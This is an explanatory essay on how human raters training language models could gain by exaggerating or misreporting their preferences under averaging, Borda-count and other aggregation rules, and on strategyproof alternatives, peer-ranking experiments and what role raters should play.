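Suppose three raters score how cautious a chatbot should be, from 1 to 10, and the developer trains it towards the average. Two raters want a 4 and the third wants a 6. If all three are honest, the average is 4.67. If the third rater reports 10 instead, the average is (4 + 4 + 10) / 3 = 6, which is what that rater wanted.

The other two can respond by reporting 1 each, which brings the average back down to 4. The third rater can't go above 10, so nobody can gain by changing their report again. Honest scores of 4, 4 and 6 have become 1, 1 and 10, and a developer looking at the reports would think the raters disagreed far more than they do.

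If the developer uses the median, the middle score, raters gain nothing by exaggerating. The median of 4, 4 and 6 is 4, and so is the median of 4, 4 and 10. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about Francis Galton's weight-guessing contest, where nobody could have pulled the median towards their own estimate by submitting a false one. The drawback is that the median ignores how far the third rater is from the others, so it would be 4 even if that rater had good reason to want a 9.

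To exaggerate effectively, a rater also needs to know the other raters' scores. The third rater needed to know that the others had reported 4. If both had reported 8, a 10 would have raised the average to 8.67, further from 6 than the 7.33 that an honest score would have produced. A preview could remove this risk by showing the new average each time the rater adjusted the score, so that the rater could try numbers until the average was 6.

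### How a choice between two answers can exaggerate

Most raters of language models choose between two answers, so they can't report a score of 10. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why these raters may still have a reason to misreport. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is.

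In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose that mentioning the grants annoys 80% of students, a loss of one point each, and helps the other 20%, a gain of ten points each. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving the grants out, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers and not by how much.

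Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting under this rule. Suppose five raters compare a detailed answer, a short answer and a nonsensical one. Three prefer the detailed answer and two prefer the short one, but all five put the nonsense last. The two who prefer the short answer then start choosing the nonsense over the detailed answer.

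| Answer | Borda count, all honest | Two raters lie | All five lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Short | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The short answer now comes first, although three of the five raters still choose the detailed answer over it. The lie works because the reward model gives each answer a single score, so when the detailed answer loses to nonsense, its score also falls relative to the short answer's. If the other three raters retaliate by choosing the nonsense over the short answer, the detailed answer returns to first place, but the nonsense rises to second.

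This result depends on the chatbot always giving the answer with the highest score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that instead chooses between two answers with the probabilities that their scores imply. If the model sees the same pairs in use as in training, pooled training serves each rater as well as a lottery in which the model picks a rater at random for each pair and copies that rater's choice. A rater who chooses falsely then only makes the model more likely to give the answer that rater likes less.

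Suppose the two lying raters value the short answer at 10, the detailed one at 9 and the nonsense at 0. If the chatbot always gives the top answer, lying raises their result from 9 to 10. If it instead picks from random pairs by probability, lying lowers their result from about 9.5 to 8.3.

Real training falls in between. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps some variety in the answers. As a developer lowers that penalty, the model comes closer to always giving the top answer. So the harder a developer trains on the scores, the more a rater can gain from such a lie.

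Wojtowicz and colleagues' honesty result also assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer. If raters' honest choices are partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, they can still exaggerate. A rater with a slight preference for short answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time, but would have more influence by choosing them every time. It seems harsh to call this dishonest, since the rater is following the instruction to choose the better answer.

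Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They trained one on both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The model ranked the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. But the range can't show whether raters disagree honestly. If developers penalise answers that raters disagree about, a small group may be able to lower an answer's score by consistently voting against it, which would give the group more reason to exaggerate.

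### Methods that make honesty pay

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for raters with differing preferences are not strategyproof. Its example has two raters, two answers and two features, which this report calls detail and warmth. The first rater values only detail, and the second values only warmth.

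| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total value, both raters honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total value, first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters report honestly, the method picks the balanced answer, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. The first rater can get the detailed answer instead by pretending to dislike warmth. That answer is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. In the worst case, a single liar can make the trained model almost useless to everyone else by claiming to care a lot about a feature that no rater cares about but that the liar's favourite answer has.

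Preventing this completely can make the model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model. Suppose ten raters each value their own favourite answer at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, and any rater's favourite only about 1. But under a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must always choose one particular voter's favourite when there are three or more options, and adding chance doesn't help much here. With OpenAI's 40 InstructGPT raters, the guarantee would fall to a fortieth of the best result. This limits what a developer can promise but doesn't predict the usual result, because raters' preferences are rarely so awkward.

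They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's feature weights from their comparisons and takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

A rater's possible gain from lying has this limit, leaving out logarithms:

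gain from lying ≤ constant × coverage × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and coverage measures how poorly those comparisons represent the things the model could do. Four times as many comparisons from each rater halve the limit. The loss compared with the best possible model, again simplified, is at most:

loss ≤ constant × √(d / k) + constant × coverage × k × √(d / n)

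Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first and quadruples the second, unless each rater also does 16 times as many comparisons, which would mean 64 times as many in total.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer can change each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. This is hard to imagine for text, where more detail usually means more words. The first term also seems to need an assumption that Kleine Buening and colleagues don't state. They treat the median preference as close to the average when there are many raters, but the two can differ if opinion is lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the median student slightly dislikes reading about grants, however many students the company asks, so the method would ignore the 20% who badly need the information.

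Wojtowicz and colleagues favour a simpler method called random dictatorship, in which chance decides whose preferences the model follows. In the caution example, the developer would pick one of the three scores at random. The third rater has no reason to report 10, because if the developer picks that score, the chatbot will be more cautious than the rater wants. The average outcome is still 4.67, the same as the average of the raters' honest scores. The researchers show that a single trained model can give every rater the same expected benefit as this lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

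The method can also go badly wrong when a few people care intensely and the majority care a little in the other direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much this matters on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. The method lost only a limited part of the best achievable benefit. On the chatbot answers, it left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did ordinary pooled training. The calculations used preferences people had already expressed with no incentive to lie, so they show how much benefit the method loses but not whether raters would be more honest under it.

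Developers could also reward honesty directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions payment schemes that can draw out truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a rule that gives truthful workers more long-term influence or pay than those who misreport. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A scheme that penalized unusual opinions as lies would also teach raters to agree with the majority.

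### What people do when exaggeration pays

No experiment seems to have given language-model raters a reason to exaggerate and measured whether they did. The closest evidence comes from people who rank each other's work.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, had 55 students on a graduate AI course play a ranking game under the Borda rule. Each of the 20 players in a game had a value from 1 to 20, and each saw the values of four others and ranked them. The combined rankings decided everyone's position. The researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings to improve their own position. In the first four rounds, the other players were honest bots, and after each round the students learned whether their ranking had helped them.

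The most effective strategy was to rank distant competitors first and close ones last. A player with value 10 who saw players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2 would honestly rank them in that order. The strategic ranking is 2, 16, 7, 12. Among students whose strategy the researchers could identify, 37% used this approach in the first round and 96% in the fourth. At first, half of these students reversed the honest order, which gains nothing on average.

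This suggests that feedback on the effects of a ranking can teach people to manipulate, and a preview is one form of that feedback. But the largest jump, from 53% to 93%, came right after the researchers gave the students a hint about how the game worked, so feedback can't explain all of the change. The students were also told to manipulate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose to. Stelmakh and colleagues used a game partly because they expected many people to be honest when grading real homework.

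An earlier experiment by Balietti and colleagues (2016), which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, comes closer to showing willingness to manipulate scores. Participants scored each other's work, and the average score decided the ranking, so the best strategy was to give everyone else the lowest score. The researchers detected manipulation by comparing the scores with a truthful reference. But those participants were competing for their own position, and a rater who makes a chatbot slightly less cautious gains much less.

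Strategic rating would also be harder to detect than cheating in peer review. Stelmakh and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether reviewers' rankings help their own submissions. On the fourth round's data, the test detected the students' manipulation in all 1,000 trials when it had honest rankings for comparison, but in only 1% of trials without them. A developer usually has neither rankings it knows to be honest nor a record of what each rater stands to gain.

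### One rater among thousands

An obvious objection is that a single rater has too little influence to bother exaggerating. If 999 raters want a caution score of 4 and one wants 6, that one rater can raise the average only from 4.002 to 4.006 by reporting 10 instead of 6. The rater loses nothing by exaggerating, so someone who cares a lot about the issue might still do it, but most people surely would not.

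The reply is weaker when a few people produce much of the data. A WebGPT contractor who supplied 10% of the ratings could raise an average from 4.2 to 4.6 in the same way. Even in a huge dataset, few raters may see a given topic, so one person could supply a large share of the ratings on, say, abortion law. Users can also organise, and a few hundred who agreed online to vote down every answer they considered too left-wing would have far more influence than one annoyed user.

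Paid raters also have to follow guidelines, and developers check their work. In the Borda example, the rater lied by choosing nonsense over a good answer, which almost any quality check would catch. To avoid being caught, a rater would have to lie only on close calls, where the developer can't tell a lie from an opinion, but there are still many of these on questions of tone or politics.

Developers mostly can't run checks of this kind on ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* describes contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers as infeasible for people who rate anonymously. But many users may have no firm preference to exaggerate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before working out how to combine them.

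For most paid rating, then, exaggeration is probably a smaller danger than carelessness. It is more likely on divisive topics, particularly if a preview shows where the other raters stand. Telling raters that their ratings train a model does little to help them exaggerate strategically, but showing them how far a rating would move the pooled result gives them almost all the information they need.

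### Whether steering the model is the rater's job

Raters may reasonably ask why they shouldn't try to influence a model they are helping to train, although the argument so far treats strategic rating as a fault. Coyne distinguishes three views of what raters are for. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence, or have authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne works out what each view means for choosing, instructing and checking raters, and the same reasoning applies to what raters should know.

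On the extension account, steering the model is the designers' job rather than the raters'. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Raters in this role need to know the guidelines and the designers' aims, but have little use for the details of training. Previews should go to the designers, who can change the guidelines if they dislike what they see. Raters could still help by flagging problems, such as a pair in which the correct answer is also much longer.

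There is an exception if the designers would themselves consider how a choice affects the model. A rater trying to match their judgment then needs the same information, and the designers would have to explain how to weigh it, or raters would each weigh it differently.

If raters provide evidence about facts, a preview of how their ratings will change the model is mostly a distraction. Whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug doesn't depend on what the model will learn from the rating, much as a witness's account of a crash shouldn't depend on the likely fine. A preview can also make raters less independent. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all follow the same preview, the majority is no better than one rater. Showing raters facts about the answer itself, such as whether a recommended television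 has the required resolution, is different because those facts concern what they are judging.

Ratings can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about which jokes are offensive. Like opinion polls, they are less useful if people answer tactically, so the developer should keep other people's ratings hidden. It could still tell raters that their answers will train a model, since people may accept a joke from a friend that they wouldn't want from a chatbot.

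The case for previews is strongest on the authority account. Coyne compares raters with authority to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree. People who decide how a system should behave ought to know what their decision will do. Raters may use that knowledge tactically, but legislators also vote tactically, and few people think they should be kept from reading bills for that reason.

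But most raters have no such authority. To have it, Coyne argues, they would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers would have to agree to follow their judgement. Contractors whom a company selects for agreeing with its researchers meet neither condition, nor do the self-selected users who press thumbs-up. Showing them a preview doesn't change this. A company that invited raters to decide how its chatbot should behave and then discarded the ratings it disliked would be doing what Coyne calls misattribution. It might appear to share responsibility for the chatbot while keeping control of it.

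An unexplained preview could also lead some raters to judge the answers while others try to influence the future model. Coyne believes that vague instructions already cause this sort of confusion and may partly explain why raters agree so little.

Coyne's solution is to separate the questions. Designers can decide whether a chatbot should sound excited, and raters can apply that decision. Raters can supply evidence about whether a dose is correct. A representative group should have authority over whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election or declines to answer. A preview is most appropriate for this last kind of question, but this is also where people disagree most sharply and have the most reason to exaggerate. A developer could tell the group what each option would make the chatbot do, hide the running totals until everyone has voted, and combine the votes by a rule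 that doesn't reward exaggeration, such as the median.
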